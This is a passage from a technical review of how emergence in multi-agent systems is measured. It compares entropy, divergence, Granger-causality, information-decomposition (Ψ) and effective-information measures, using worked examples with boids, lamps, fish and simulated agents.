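| DETect and its successor | Each agent's local observations | No description of the behaviour | Times when it begins or ends |
| Compression | Recorded paths | Similar recordings for comparison | A score for order |
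| Clustered heat maps | Recorded paths | An interpretation of each group | Groups of similar behaviour |
| Changed concepts | Trained agents | A list of concepts | Which concepts affect behaviour |
| Gradients | Trained agents | What counts as each agent's state | A ranking of agents |

Complex events, comparison with a known flock and EB-DEVS can find only behaviour that someone has already described, measured or recorded. Compression, heat maps, interaction counts, and DETect and its successor can draw attention to new behaviour. Gradients can too, but only if the behaviour affects how the agents depend on one another.

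Each of these methods still relies on an assumption about what emergence looks like, and some behaviours will not fit it. Under Bar-Yam's parity rule, for example, any two of the three robots' lamps go on and off independently. The singular values depend only on how pairs of rows vary together, so in a long recording the robots would look like pure noise. The linear regression in DETect would also miss the rule, because no lamp has a linear relationship with either of the others.

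When one of these methods detects something new, it returns only a time, a score or a group of similar runs, and a person has to work out what the agents were doing. They can then define the behaviour as a complex event and search for it automatically in later runs.

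## Can entropy measure emergence?

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable's value. It falls as a system becomes more orderly, so several research groups have used it to measure emergence. Some give the highest score to perfect order, and others to pure randomness.

### Emergence as a fall in entropy

Mnif and Müller-Schloer (2011), in *Quantitative Emergence*, equate emergence with order that a group produces by itself. They work in organic computing, a branch of engineering that aims to build technical systems that organise themselves. Richter (2009), in *Controlled Self-Organisation Using Learning Classifier Systems*, sets out the calculation:

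1. Choose an attribute that every agent has, such as its colour or x-coordinate, and list the possible values.
2. Record each agent's value at one moment, and calculate the share of agents with each value.
3. Calculate the entropy H of these shares.
4. Subtract H from H_max, the entropy the attribute would have if all the values were equally common.

Richter's example has nine balls, each red or green. If the colours split five to four, the entropy is 0.99 bits. The maximum for two colours is 1 bit, so the emergence is 0.01 bits. If eight balls share a colour, the entropy and the emergence are both 0.50 bits.

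Dividing the result by H_max gives a relative emergence between 0 and 1. An engineer can calculate this for several attributes and plot the scores on a radar chart, which serves as a "fingerprint" of the system at that moment. Richter uses the scores only to rank states, so 0.4 means more emergence than 0.2 but not twice as much.

According to Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, the basic idea was to subtract the entropy at the end of a process from the entropy at the start. This has two faults. The starting point is arbitrary, so a flock that had already gathered when the recording began would score nothing. Entropy also changes when the observer describes the system differently. The full formula deals with both:

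emergence = H_max − H − ΔH_view

Using H_max removes the dependence on the starting point. The last term, ΔH_view, is the fall in entropy caused by a change in the observer's description. Yuan and colleagues call it an entropy increase, but the subtraction works only if a fall counts as positive. Suppose eight agents are spread evenly over four cells, which gives an entropy of 2 bits. If the observer merges the cells in pairs, the entropy drops to 1 bit although no agent has moved. ΔH_view is then 1 bit, and subtracting it keeps the emergence at zero.

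Richter applied the measure to simulated chickens, which crowd round a wounded bird and peck at it. The program scored the x-coordinates and y-coordinates separately, and a high score was supposed to indicate a dangerous crowd. But very different layouts can have the same score. For example, five chickens on a three-by-three grid have a relative emergence of about 0.14 on each axis whether they form a cross in the middle or an L along two edges. Both layouts have one column of three chickens and two columns of one, and the same is true of the rows. Three chickens in a diagonal line would score zero on both axes, because each has a column and a row to itself.

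Richter found the measure acceptable in practice because the simulated chickens are always drawn towards wounded ones and so never form the layouts that give misleading scores. This is a fair defence of using it in that simulation, but it depends on the designer already knowing what the chickens would do.

### Comparing two distributions

The chicken layouts get the same score because entropy depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which value has which share. Suppose five of eight agents are in the first of four cells and each of the other cells holds one. Later, five are in the last cell and each of the others holds one. The crowd has moved from one end to the other, but the entropy is 1.55 bits both times.

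Fisch, Janicke and colleagues (2010), in *Quantitative Emergence*, proposed a refinement that repairs this fault. They compare two probability distributions directly, using a divergence, which is a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The best-known is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂(q(x)/p(x))

Here *p* is a reference distribution, such as an earlier one, and *q* is the current one. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical, and about 1.16 bits for the crowd that moved from the first cell to the last.

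If the reference is complete disorder, meaning an even spread over all the values, the divergence equals H_max − H. This is Mnif and Müller-Schloer's measure without the correction for the observer's description. The refinement also allows other references. It works with continuous variables, such as exact positions, so the observer doesn't have to divide the space into cells.

However, Yuan and colleagues report that the method takes a lot of computation and that the distributions are hard to estimate accurately. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of attributes. Four attributes (two coordinates, heading and speed), each divided into ten ranges, give 10,000 combinations, far more than a flock of 150 birds could fill. A later version approximates the distribution with a sum of bell curves, which Yuan and colleagues say gave better results.

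The Kullback–Leibler divergence also has no upper limit and depends on which distribution comes first. If eight agents spread evenly across four cells all gather in one, the divergence is 2 bits in the direction given above. In the other direction it is infinite, because three cells that once held agents are now empty. Other divergences avoid this problem.

A more basic difficulty is that a divergence measures any change, including a loss of order. If a flock breaks up, H_max − H falls, but the divergence from the earlier flock rises. Yuan and colleagues explain that the refinement treats emergence as an unexpected or unpredictable change in the distribution behind the observations. Tomforde, Kantert and Sick, in *Measuring Self-organisation at Runtime*, define self-organisation in almost the same words, so the same quantity can count as a measure of either emergence or self-organisation,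 depending on the paper.

Tomforde and colleagues apply the divergence to the messages that agents send one another, which an outsider can observe without knowing how the agents work. Their example is a city whose traffic-light controllers negotiate "green waves" for the busiest routes. The waves run towards the centre in the morning and away from it in the afternoon. When the controllers renegotiate, the pattern of messages changes and the divergence should rise, though Tomforde and colleagues had not yet simulated this. They note that the method would miss a reorganisation in which all the agents broadcast to one another in regular rounds, because the pattern of messages would hardly change from one round to the next.

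### Emergence as new information

Gershenson and Fernández (2012), in *Complexity and Information*, start from a different idea. They define emergence as new information that a process produces, and measure it as the ratio of the information that comes out to the information that went in. "Information" here means entropy, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. If the input is random, its information is 1, and the measures become very simple:

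- **Emergence:** E = the normalised entropy of the output
- **Self-organisation:** S = 1 − E
- **Complexity:** C = 4E(1 − E)

The factor of 4 makes the highest possible complexity 1, which occurs when E and S are both one half.

Gershenson and Fernández tested the measures on rows of cells that are each on or off. Each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Rule 0 switches every cell off, so E is 0 and S is 1. Rule 30 produces a pattern that looks random, and its E is close to 1. Gershenson and Fernández accept that random processes have the highest emergence on this measure, because the most information emerges from them.

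They also simulated 1,000 random networks of 100 on–off nodes. E was low when the nodes had few connections, because they soon stopped changing, and high when they had many, because they kept changing erratically. Complexity (C) was highest when each node had between two and three inputs on average, which is where other methods place the boundary between order and chaos in networks of this size. This agreement is the best evidence for the measures, although it supports C more than E.

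E does not distinguish new information from information that the process only passes on. A process that copies a random input unchanged outputs as much information as it takes in, so E is 1 although nothing new has appeared. Gershenson and Fernández noticed a milder form of this problem. Under two of the rules, patterns only slide sideways along the row, but they appeared complex because the cells changed.

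### Opposite scores for the same agents

The two schools reach opposite conclusions about the eight agents as they gather. Gershenson and Fernández calculated entropy from each node's successive states, but their formulas work equally well on the agents' positions at one moment.

| Agents in each cell | Entropy | Mnif and Müller-Schloer's emergence | Gershenson and Fernández's E | S | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
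| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 bits | 0 bits | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 4, 0, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers conflict because the definitions of emergence conflict. Mnif and Müller-Schloer equate it with new order, which reduces the information needed to describe a system, while Gershenson and Fernández equate it with new information. Dividing Mnif and Müller-Schloer's emergence by its maximum of 2 bits gives 0, 0.5 and 1, the same values as in the column for S. Their relative emergence is exactly what Gershenson and Fernández call self-organisation.

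De Wolf and Holvoet's definitions support neither school. They require a coherent pattern, which random motion lacks, so a high E is not evidence of emergence. A high score for order is not enough either. A flock can also meet both definitions, whereas E and S always move in opposite directions.

Gershenson and Fernández acknowledge that this seems counterintuitive, since many systems appear to have a lot of both. They reply that these are the systems with the highest C. But C can also be high when there is no interaction. Suppose a lone boid chooses its direction at random at every step, flying west 11% of the time and east 89%. Its entropy is 0.5 bits out of a possible 1, so C is 1, the maximum, as it would be for a coin with the same bias.

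### Mean information gain

In October 2025, Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi (2025), in *Quantifying Emergent Behaviors in Agent-Based Models using Mean Information Gain*, proposed a measure that takes account of how agents are arranged. It uses a grid in which each cell is either occupied or empty:

G = −Σ P(s, n) log₂ P(s|n)

Here *s* is the state of a cell and *n* is the state of its neighbour in a given direction. P(s, n) is the probability of finding that pair of states, and P(s|n) is the probability of *s* once *n* is known. G is therefore the uncertainty that remains about a cell's state once its neighbour's state is known. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi average G over the neighbours above, below, left and right.

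In a long row where occupied and empty cells alternate, half the cells are occupied, so the ordinary entropy is 1 bit. But G is zero, because anyone who sees one cell knows the next. If half the cells are instead occupied at random, G is 1 bit.

The test used a biased random walk. The agents start at random positions in a room. At each step, an agent picks another at random from those it can see and moves one cell towards it. If it sees nobody, it moves at random. Two settings control the shape of the agents' field of view and whether they can share a cell. The four combinations produced four kinds of behaviour, which match Stephen Wolfram's classification of cellular automata. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi ran each combination at least 100 times, for between 1,000 and 20,000 steps.

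| Behaviour | What the agents did | Mean G, with standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Convergent | Collapsed into a single point | 0.119 ± 0.002 |
| Periodic | Gathered into clusters that moved back and forth | 0.135 ± 0.020 |
| Complex | Moved almost chaotically, but tended to travel together | 0.928 ± 0.003 |
| Chaotic | Showed no recognisable pattern | 0.978 ± 0.001 |

G clearly separates the two orderly behaviours, convergent and periodic, from the two disorderly ones, complex and chaotic. It barely separates convergent from periodic, because their means differ by less than the standard deviation for periodic runs. The complex and chaotic scores are also close, but they vary so little that the gap is easy to see.

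Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi used other variables to confirm the distinctions within each pair. In periodic runs the agents' positions still varied near the end, while in convergent runs they were fixed. In chaotic runs the agents' average position stayed near where it began, while in complex runs it wandered through the room, as if the group were a single large agent taking a random walk. This collective movement is the most obvious candidate for emergence in the model, and the evidence for it is the average position, not G.

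Crowding may also explain some of the large gap between the pairs. G can't exceed the ordinary entropy of a cell's state, so it has to be low when the agents pile up in a few cells, however those cells are arranged. A score of 0.93 is possible only if roughly a third to two thirds of the cells are occupied. Rodríguez-Falcón and Stucchi suggest recording the number of agents in each cell, which would show such piles in more detail.

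The test shows that G can rank four known behaviours in one model from most to least orderly, but not that it can classify an unfamiliar system, because the researchers first identified the behaviours by eye and did not set cut-off scores to try on new runs. Like E, G is highest for chaos, so a higher score doesn't mean more emergence, if emergence means a coherent pattern.

### What the observer chooses

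All these scores depend on which attribute the observer records. Balls in neat rows with mixed colours are orderly by position but disorderly by colour. Bar-Yam's three robots must always have an odd number of lamps lit. If the observer records a single lamp, it is on half the time, so its entropy is at the maximum and Mnif and Müller-Schloer's measure gives zero. If the observer records all three lamps, only four of the eight possible states occur, all equally often, so H is 2 bits, H_max is 3 bits and the emergence is 1 bit.

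E also depends on whether one calculates entropy across agents or over time. If the eight agents sit two to a cell and never move, their positions at any moment have the maximum entropy, so E is 1. But E is 0 if calculated from each agent's positions over time, because those never change.

Grouping the data differently can have just as large an effect. In one of Gershenson and Fernández's examples, a cell alternates between on and off at each step. E is 1 when the steps are taken singly, because on and off are equally common, but 0 when they are taken in pairs, because every pair is the same. They recommend calculating the measures at several scales and comparing the results. This shows how the measures depend on scale, but the observer must still decide which scale matters.

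Very fine groupings are also a problem because a small sample cannot fill them. Eight agents can occupy at most eight cells, so their entropy can't exceed 3 bits. On a grid of 1,024 cells, H_max is 10 bits, and Mnif and Müller-Schloer's measure would give at least 7 bits of emergence even to agents scattered at random. Gershenson and Fernández found the same effect in a string of 32 binary digits. Its normalised entropy fell from 0.90 for single digits to 0.19 for groups of eight, whereas the entropy of a random string of about a million digits stayed close to 1 at every group size. Scores are therefore comparable only between systems with similar numbers of agents and the same grouping.

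### Order imposed from outside

Entropy doesn't measure where the order came from, however carefully the observer chooses the attribute and the cells. Mnif and Müller-Schloer's formula gives 2 bits whether the eight agents end up in one cell because they attract one another, because someone herds them there, or because each walks to a food trough without noticing the others. Richter says the order must develop without outside intervention, but this condition is in the definition, not the formula, so an observer has to check it separately.

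A null model would help with the trough example. One could simulate the same agents with their responses to one another switched off, and use the resulting distribution as the reference for the divergence. Agents that walk to the trough independently would then score zero, because they would gather there with or without those responses. Like the grammar-based approach, this requires a model that can run without the interactions.

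Another option is to measure how much the agents depend on one another. Yuan and colleagues describe a measure by Holzer and de Meer that compares the joint entropy of all the communications between agents with the sum of their individual entropies. If the communications are independent, the two are equal. The more the communications depend on one another, the further the joint entropy falls below the sum. Eight agents that each sent random messages would show no gap, however orderly their positions were. As with mutual information, a shared outside influence could also produce a gap.

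## Does the group's state predict more than its members' states do?

A flock can be orderly even if its overall state has no bearing on what happens next. Some researchers therefore measure emergence by prediction instead of order. If a flock's centre of mass predicts the flock's future better than the states of the individual birds do, the flock seems to have some autonomy from its members. But anyone who knows where every bird is can work out the centre of mass, so it is hard to see how the centre could improve the prediction.

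### Autonomy and dependence

An early measure builds on Granger causality, an idea from economics. Variable A "Granger-causes" variable B if the pasts of both variables predict B's future better than B's past alone does. Researchers fit two models that predict B from its own past, one of which also uses A's past. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' error variances.

Seth (2010), in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality*, used this idea to define a process that both depends on its parts and is autonomous from them. A macro variable is "G-emergent" if it meets two conditions:

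- **Autonomy:** its past helps predict its own future, beyond what the parts' past supplies.
- **Dependence:** the parts' past helps predict its future, beyond what its own past supplies.

Yuan and colleagues define the degree of emergence as the autonomy score multiplied by the average dependence score. Suppose a model that uses only the boids' past predicts the flock's centre with an error variance of 4, and adding the centre's own past reduces this to 2. The autonomy score is ln(4/2) = 0.69. If the dependence score averages 0.4 across the boids, the emergence is 0.69 × 0.4 = 0.28. A variable that fails either condition therefore scores zero, as would a clock on the wall, which is autonomous from the flock but doesn't depend on it.

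These scores are closely related to measures of information. *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* connects Granger causality to transfer entropy, which is the information one variable's past carries about a second variable's next state, beyond what the second variable's own past provides. For normally distributed variables, if adding the first variable's past halves the variance of the prediction error, the transfer entropy is half a bit.

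Seth tested the measure on simulated flocks of boids, using the centre of mass as the macro variable. Yuan and colleagues say that emergence rose as Seth made the boids aggregate more strongly. The centre of mass also helped predict the movements of individual boids, which Seth described as downward causation.

These results are harder to interpret because, as Barnett and Seth (2021) point out in *Dynamical independence*, a macro variable computed from the parts adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the parts' full history. This applies to predictions of the parts as well as of the whole, so they conclude that there is no downward causation in this sense. If a centre of mass appears autonomous, the prediction model must therefore be leaving out information about the boids, for example because it looks back only a few steps or assumes the wrong kind of relationship. Yuan and colleagues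 also object that the result depends on the regression method.

Barnett and Seth propose a different criterion, which reverses Seth's second condition. A macro variable is "dynamically independent" if knowing the parts' history does not improve predictions made from the variable's own past. In their example of a galaxy, the stars' average position and total momentum are enough to predict the future values of those two quantities perfectly, without any data on individual stars. Most other ways of condensing the stars' data into a few numbers lack this property.

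The galaxy counts as emergent under dynamical independence but not under Seth's measure. The individual stars add nothing to the prediction, so the dependence score is zero, and so is Seth's measure of emergence. Dynamical independence has its own weakness, because it doesn't require the macro variable to be predictable. If ten lamps switch on and off at random, nothing predicts whether the number of lit lamps will be odd, so the lamps' history adds nothing to the prediction. That variable is dynamically independent, but few people would call it emergent.

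### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Another way round the difficulty is to compare the macro variable with the parts taken one at a time. This requires a way to separate what each part contributes from what the parts contribute only together. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, divides the information that several sources carry about a target into three kinds:

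- **Unique** information is available from one source but not from the others.
- **Redundant** information is available from more than one source.
- **Synergistic** information is available only from a combination of sources.

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, illustrate this with a person's two eyes. Colour information is redundant because either eye alone provides it. Depth information that comes from combining the two views is synergistic.

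The table gives exact values for a small example with three lamps. Lamps A and B each go on and off at random, and lamp C responds to them. In the first row, C follows an "exclusive or" rule, lighting when exactly one of A and B is on.

| How C works | Information from A alone | From B alone | From both | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On if exactly one of A and B is on | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit | Synergistic |
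| Copies A, and B is unrelated | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| Copies A, and B always matches A | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |

Under the exclusive-or rule, an observer who sees both A and B can predict C with certainty, but seeing only that A is on doesn't help, because B is equally likely to be on or off. Bar-Yam's parity rule works the same way, since any two of the three robots' lamps determine the third.

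Most real cases mix the three kinds, which makes the decomposition harder. For two sources, there are four unknown amounts: the redundancy, the unique information in each source, and the synergy. But researchers can measure only three quantities: the information from the first source, from the second, and from both together. They need a further definition, usually a formula for redundancy, to work out the four amounts.

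### Causal emergence as synergy

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas and colleagues use this decomposition to define causal emergence. A macro variable is causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. A stricter version requires that no group of *k* or fewer parts carries that information. Other researchers use "causal emergence" to mean a gain in causal power at a coarser level of description.

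The macro variable must also add nothing to a prediction that already uses the complete present state of the parts. Any variable computed from the parts meets this condition. The definition is compatible with Barnett and Seth's argument because the macro variable is compared with each part alone, not with all of them together.

Rosas and colleagues prove that a system has a causally emergent variable if and only if its parts carry synergistic information about its future. The amount of synergy limits how much any macro variable can add to what the parts predict individually. In principle, researchers can therefore test whether a system is capable of emergence without first choosing a macro variable. But the test requires decomposing the information the parts carry, which soon becomes unmanageable because the number of terms rises from four for two parts to 18 for three and 7,579 for five.

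The theory divides synergy into two kinds. Suppose three robots start with a random combination of lamps on and off:

- **Causal decoupling.** At each step, the lamps change to a new random combination. If the number of lit lamps was odd, it stays odd with probability 0.9, and if it was even, it stays even with the same probability. Nobody can predict any individual lamp, even from the complete state of all three, but the group's parity (whether the number is odd or even) predicts its own future.
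- **Downward causation.** The first robot lights its lamp if the number of lit lamps was odd one step earlier, and the other two lamps are random. The state of the group determines one lamp, although no single lamp helps predict it.

A system can have both downward causation and causal decoupling, which together account for all of its synergy. Rosas and colleagues describe a purely decoupled variable as "a sort of statistical ghost", which persists without affecting any individual part.

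They say their theory is separate from Chalmers's strong emergence because it concerns prediction, and Chalmers's definition concerns what someone could deduce. The parity examples are not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense either, because they are simple enough to have short-cut derivations.

### A score for one macro variable

Because the full decomposition is so hard to compute, Rosas and colleagues also provide a simpler score, Ψ (psi):

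Ψ = I(V;V′) − Σⱼ I(Xⱼ;V′)

Here V is the macro variable now, V′ is the same variable later, and Xⱼ is the present state of part *j*. The first term is the information V carries about V′. The second adds up the information each part alone carries about V′.

In the parity example, the parity is odd or even with equal probability, so its entropy is 1 bit. Given the present parity, the next one stays the same with probability 0.9, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The present parity therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information about the next one. No lamp alone carries any information about the next parity, so Ψ is 0.53 bits.

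Suppose ten lamps start either all on or all off, with equal probability, and never change. The macro variable, their shared state, provides 1 bit of information about its own future. Each lamp's state also provides 1 bit about that future, so Ψ is 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

The table compares these systems with two others, and each system has ten robots. In the third, each robot has a red lamp and a blue lamp. The red lamps are always in the same state as one another, and the blue lamps' parity tends to stay the same. The macro variable records both the red lamps' state and the blue lamps' parity.

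| System | Macro variable about its own future | Sum over the parts | Ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity preserved with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Ten identical copies | 1 | 10 | −9 |
| Both at once | 1.53 | 10 | −8.47 |
| Parity determines one robot's next lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A positive Ψ is enough to establish causal emergence. The sum includes all the information each part carries about the macro variable's future, and it counts information shared by several parts more than once. It can therefore overstate the parts' separate contributions but never understate them. If the macro variable carries more information about its own future than the sum, the excess must be synergistic.

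A zero or negative Ψ is inconclusive. The ten copies and the third system both have large negative scores, but the copies have no synergy and the third system has 0.53 bits. In the last system, the group's parity affects the future only through one lamp. The other lamps are random, so the next parity is random too, and Ψ does not detect the effect. A companion score, Δ, detects it with a value of 1 bit, because Δ compares the information that the macro variable and the parts carry about the future of a single part.

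The guarantee for positive scores also requires the macro variable to be computed from the parts. Rosas and colleagues warn that an unrelated variable will have a positive Ψ if its own past predicts its future. The time shown on a wall clock, for example, would have a positive Ψ.

### Particles and flocks

Rosas and colleagues first tested the score on gliders and other stable patterns, or "particles", in the Game of Life. They placed two particles facing each other on a 15-by-15 grid, with types and positions chosen at random, and ran the rules for 1,000 steps. They treated the 225 cells as the parts and the types of particle present, regardless of position or orientation, as the macro variable.

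The particle types at the start carried 0.99 bits of information about the types at the end. Ψ was 0.58 bits, so the cells' separate contributions came to only about 0.41 bits. This establishes causal emergence relative to single cells, but single cells are a weak baseline. Because the particles' positions varied, whether one particular cell was alive revealed little about which particles were there. A group of five cells could reveal much more, since a whole glider has only five living cells. Testing every group of five would mean checking about 4.6 billion groups.

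Rosas and colleagues also suggest that the particles may be causally decoupled from the cells. Their criterion requires that the macro variable carry no information about any individual cell's future. The most they found was 0.009 bits, which is very small but not zero, so the evidence for decoupling is suggestive at best.

The second test used ten boids, with their centre of mass as the macro variable. Ψ was positive only at intermediate levels of avoidance, where flocks kept forming and breaking up. When avoidance was high, the boids scattered and their centre of mass was hard to predict. When there was no avoidance, the centre was easy to predict from its own current position, but the predictive information from each boid, added together, was greater still.

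The team also applied Ψ outside multi-agent systems, to recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain. The macro variable was the monkey's wrist position, as estimated from those recordings. As a control, the researchers shuffled the wrist positions in time, so that the estimate no longer had any meaningful connection to the movement, and repeated the whole analysis. The score was significantly lower than with the real data. A positive Ψ is more informative when there is a baseline like this to compare it with.

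### Counting shared information only once

In January 2026, Sas and colleagues published corrected versions of Ψ. If *n* parts all carry the same information about the group's future, the sum subtracts it *n* times when it should do so once. Their first correction adds it back *n* − 1 times:

Ψ₁ = Ψ + (*n* − 1) × R

R is the information that all the parts share about the macro variable's future. Sas and colleagues estimate it with "minimum mutual information", the smallest amount that any one part carries. In the system with red and blue lamps, every robot carries 1 bit, so R is 1. The correction raises the score from −8.47 to 0.53, which equals the synergy. For the ten identical copies, it raises the score from −9 to 0.

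Further corrections deal with information shared by nine parts, then eight, and so on. The fully corrected measure captures synergy directly. When shared information is measured by minimum mutual information, the corrected measure equals the information the macro variable carries about its own future minus the most that any single part carries about that future.

Sas and colleagues ran the boid simulation 20 times at each of three avoidance settings. They also analysed ten ayu, a Japanese river fish, that another team had filmed from above in a shallow tank. They used six recordings, each 10,000 frames or a little over eight minutes long, and took the school's centre of mass as the macro variable.

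| Group | Behaviour | Ψ | After the first correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boids, avoidance 0 | Circle tightly | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Boids, avoidance 0.1 | Stay together but keep changing formation | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Boids, avoidance 0.2 | Scatter | 0.34 | Almost unchanged |
| Ten fish | Swim as a school, at varying distances | −0.01 | 0.98 |

The correction changes the score of the tightly circling flock most. Judging from the figures, all ten boids in this flock shared about 14 times as much information about the centre's future as those in the intermediate flock. Its original score also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.65.

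The scattered boids had a positive score even before the correction, although Rosas and colleagues had reported that the test did not detect emergence at high avoidance. The score is not much use for telling whether a group is flocking if such nearly random motion counts as emergent.

The fish results show why the correction matters. The fish were visibly schooling, but their original score was close to zero because their movements were so similar. Sas and colleagues had expected the fish to resemble the intermediate flock, and after the correction both had clearly positive scores.

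The fish's score for downward causation, Δ, remained negative, moving only from −1.28 to −1.10. A negative Δ is as inconclusive as a negative Ψ, so Sas and colleagues go too far in taking this to suggest that there was no downward causation.

### Is there a peak between order and disorder?

After the full correction, the tightly circling flock scored highest, the intermediate flock second, and the scattered boids still last. Rosas and colleagues had found that the intermediate flock scored highest, and said that Seth's earlier results agreed. That result fitted a popular idea that emergence is strongest somewhere between rigid order and randomness.

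The reversal suggests that the drop on the orderly side of this peak came from Ψ subtracting the same information up to ten times. An orderly flock has more shared information, so the repeated subtraction lowered its original score more. Correcting for redundancy makes little difference on the other side, where the score still falls as the boids scatter.

Other measures can also produce a peak through their formulas. Gershenson and Fernández's complexity score, for example, is zero at both extremes by definition.

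The reversal should also be treated with caution. It involves only three settings of one model. The intermediate flock was still ahead by 0.12 after the first correction, and the order changed only with the full correction, although Sas and colleagues also report very little further redundancy to correct. They say that researchers should explore more settings and other kinds of movement before drawing a firm conclusion.

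### No agreed measure of redundancy

The original Ψ does not require a formula for redundancy. Its guarantee holds for any decomposition that meets a few basic conditions, such as never assigning a negative amount of synergy. The corrected scores do require one, and researchers have proposed many formulas without agreeing on which to use.

The choice of macro variable can determine whether there is any emergence. Suppose two boids each pick east or west at random, independently, and never change direction. Let the macro variable be the pair of headings. It carries 2 bits about its own future, and each boid carries 1 bit about that future, so Ψ is 2 − (1 + 1) = 0. That seems right, because the boids don't interact.

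Minimum mutual information, however, counts 1 bit as redundant because each boid carries 1 bit, even though the bits are different, one about each boid's heading. The corrected score is therefore 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 bit of emergence, although the two boids never interact. Formulas designed to avoid this problem give zero redundancy here, so the score stays at 0.

Sas and colleagues reply that different formulas tend to give qualitatively similar results in practice. They chose minimum mutual information because it is quick to compute and behaves much like several alternatives when the variables are normally distributed. This is reasonable support for the direction of the change in the fish, where the movements were similar, but weaker support for the exact scores or for a ranking that depends on small differences.

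### The choice of parts and macro variable

Synergy also depends on how the observer divides the system into parts. In the exclusive-or example, lamps A and B carry 1 bit of synergistic information about C. But the observer could instead describe the two lamps by whether they differ and whether A is on. This description contains the same information as the states of A and B, because B can be worked out from it. Whether the lamps differ is enough on its own to determine C, so the 1 bit is now unique information instead of synergistic information.

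Mediano and colleagues, who give this example, consider the dependence a strength because a theory of how wholes relate to their parts should give different answers when the parts change. This argument is persuasive for boids, robots and fish, which are obvious units, but less so for electrodes that each pick up a mixture of signals from different parts of the brain. Barnett and Seth's measure avoids the issue because its value doesn't depend on how the observer labels the system's states.

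The choice of macro variable also matters. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) criticises earlier work that used variables such as the centre of mass for not showing how to describe the system's dynamics purely in terms of those variables. Ψ measures only how well the chosen variable predicts itself, and a flock's centre might predict its own path well without helping to predict when the flock will split.

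Sangati, Sangati and colleagues (2023), in *Between Individual Brains and Collective Behavior*, show how many choices even a small group allows. They evolved three simulated agents, each with four artificial neurons, to travel as far as possible while staying close together. They then set up Ψ in three ways:

| Macro variable | Parts |
|---|---|
| The group's distance from the start | Each agent's distance from the start |
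| Each agent's distance from the start | The outputs of the agents' neurons |
| The group's distance from the start | The outputs of the agents' neurons |

In all three, the macro variable depends on information that the listed parts leave out. An agent's position depends on everything its neurons have done since the start, not only on their present output. The group's distance from the start was measured to its centre of mass, so it also depends on the agents' directions. If two agents are each 100 units from the start, their centre of mass is 100 units away when they are together, but at the start when they are in opposite directions. A positive Ψ could therefore arise partly because the listed parts are incomplete, as it does for the clock.

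The same problem affects the results on boids and fish. Before calculating Ψ, Sas and colleagues replaced each boid's position with the change in its distance from the flock's centre. They did this to remove some of the shared information and to avoid difficulties at the edges of the simulated space. But if a rigid flock flies across the space, these changes are all zero, whichever way the centre moves. For the fish, they used changes in distance from the middle of the tank, which also leave out direction.

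The centre of mass can be computed from the boids' full positions but not from the data that represented the boids in the calculation, so the mathematical guarantee for positive scores does not strictly apply. One check would be to pair the boids from one run with the centre of mass from another. If Ψ were still positive, it would be measuring the smoothness of the centre's path rather than the centre's relation to the boids.

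### Prediction and causation

Despite the name "causal emergence", Ψ measures prediction. A group can have a positive corrected score because something outside it influences all its members.

Ten rubber ducks float down a river without responding to one another. The current carries them all the same distance, which varies from race to race. Each duck also bobs ahead or behind at random, by a different amount at each moment. Averaging over the ten ducks cancels most of the bobbing, so their average position is a better predictor than any one duck's position. If both kinds of variation are normally distributed with the same variance, and the shared distance stays constant between two measurements close together, the average position carries 1.26 bits of information about its own next value, while a single duck's position carries 0.44 bits about that same value.

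The original Ψ is 1.26 − 10 × 0.44, or about −3.1. The corrected score is 0.83, so by that measure the ducks show clear causal emergence without any interaction. Part of the school of fish's score could come from a similar effect, if all ten fish responded to the same feature of the tank.

Mediano and colleagues reply that the theory does not depend on any particular view of what causation is. Its quantities depend only on the probabilities that link the present state to the future one. The results concern prediction if these probabilities come from passive observation, but can have a causal interpretation, given some further assumptions, if they come from experiments that set the present state. They add that the two kinds of analysis agree when researchers have measured all the relevant variables.

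In the duck example, the missing variable is the current. The distance it has carried the group would provide 1.73 bits of information about the ducks' next average position. If the researchers included that distance as one of the parts, it would predict that position better than the ducks' current average does, and the fully corrected score would fall below zero. But with real animals, researchers rarely know whether they have measured every relevant variable.

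Simulations allow more direct tests. A researcher could switch off the boids' responses to one another and recalculate the score as a baseline. They could also move several boids without moving the centre of mass, then move them in ways that shift it. If only the second kind of change affected where the centre went next, that would be good evidence that the centre captures what matters for the flock's path.

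## Can a coarser description of a system have more causal power?

Ψ compares a whole with its parts. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel instead compares a detailed description of a whole system with a coarser one. Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi introduced this approach in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro* (2013). In their examples, the detailed description completely determines the coarse one, yet causes and effects are more closely linked in the coarse one. They call this causal emergence, a name that Rosas and colleagues later used for a different idea.

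### Effective information

Hoel and his co-authors measure causal power with "effective information". The calculation has four steps:

1. List the system's possible states and the probability that each leads to each of the others.
2. Set the system to every state equally often, instead of waiting for the states to occur naturally.
3. Calculate the mutual information between the state chosen and the state that follows. This is the effective information.
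4. Merge some of the states, average their transition probabilities, and repeat the calculation, now setting each merged state equally often.

If a coarser description scores higher than the detailed one, the difference is the amount of causal emergence.

Suppose two robots each have a lamp. If both lamps are on, they stay on. Otherwise, the next state is equally likely to be both off, only the first on, or only the second on.

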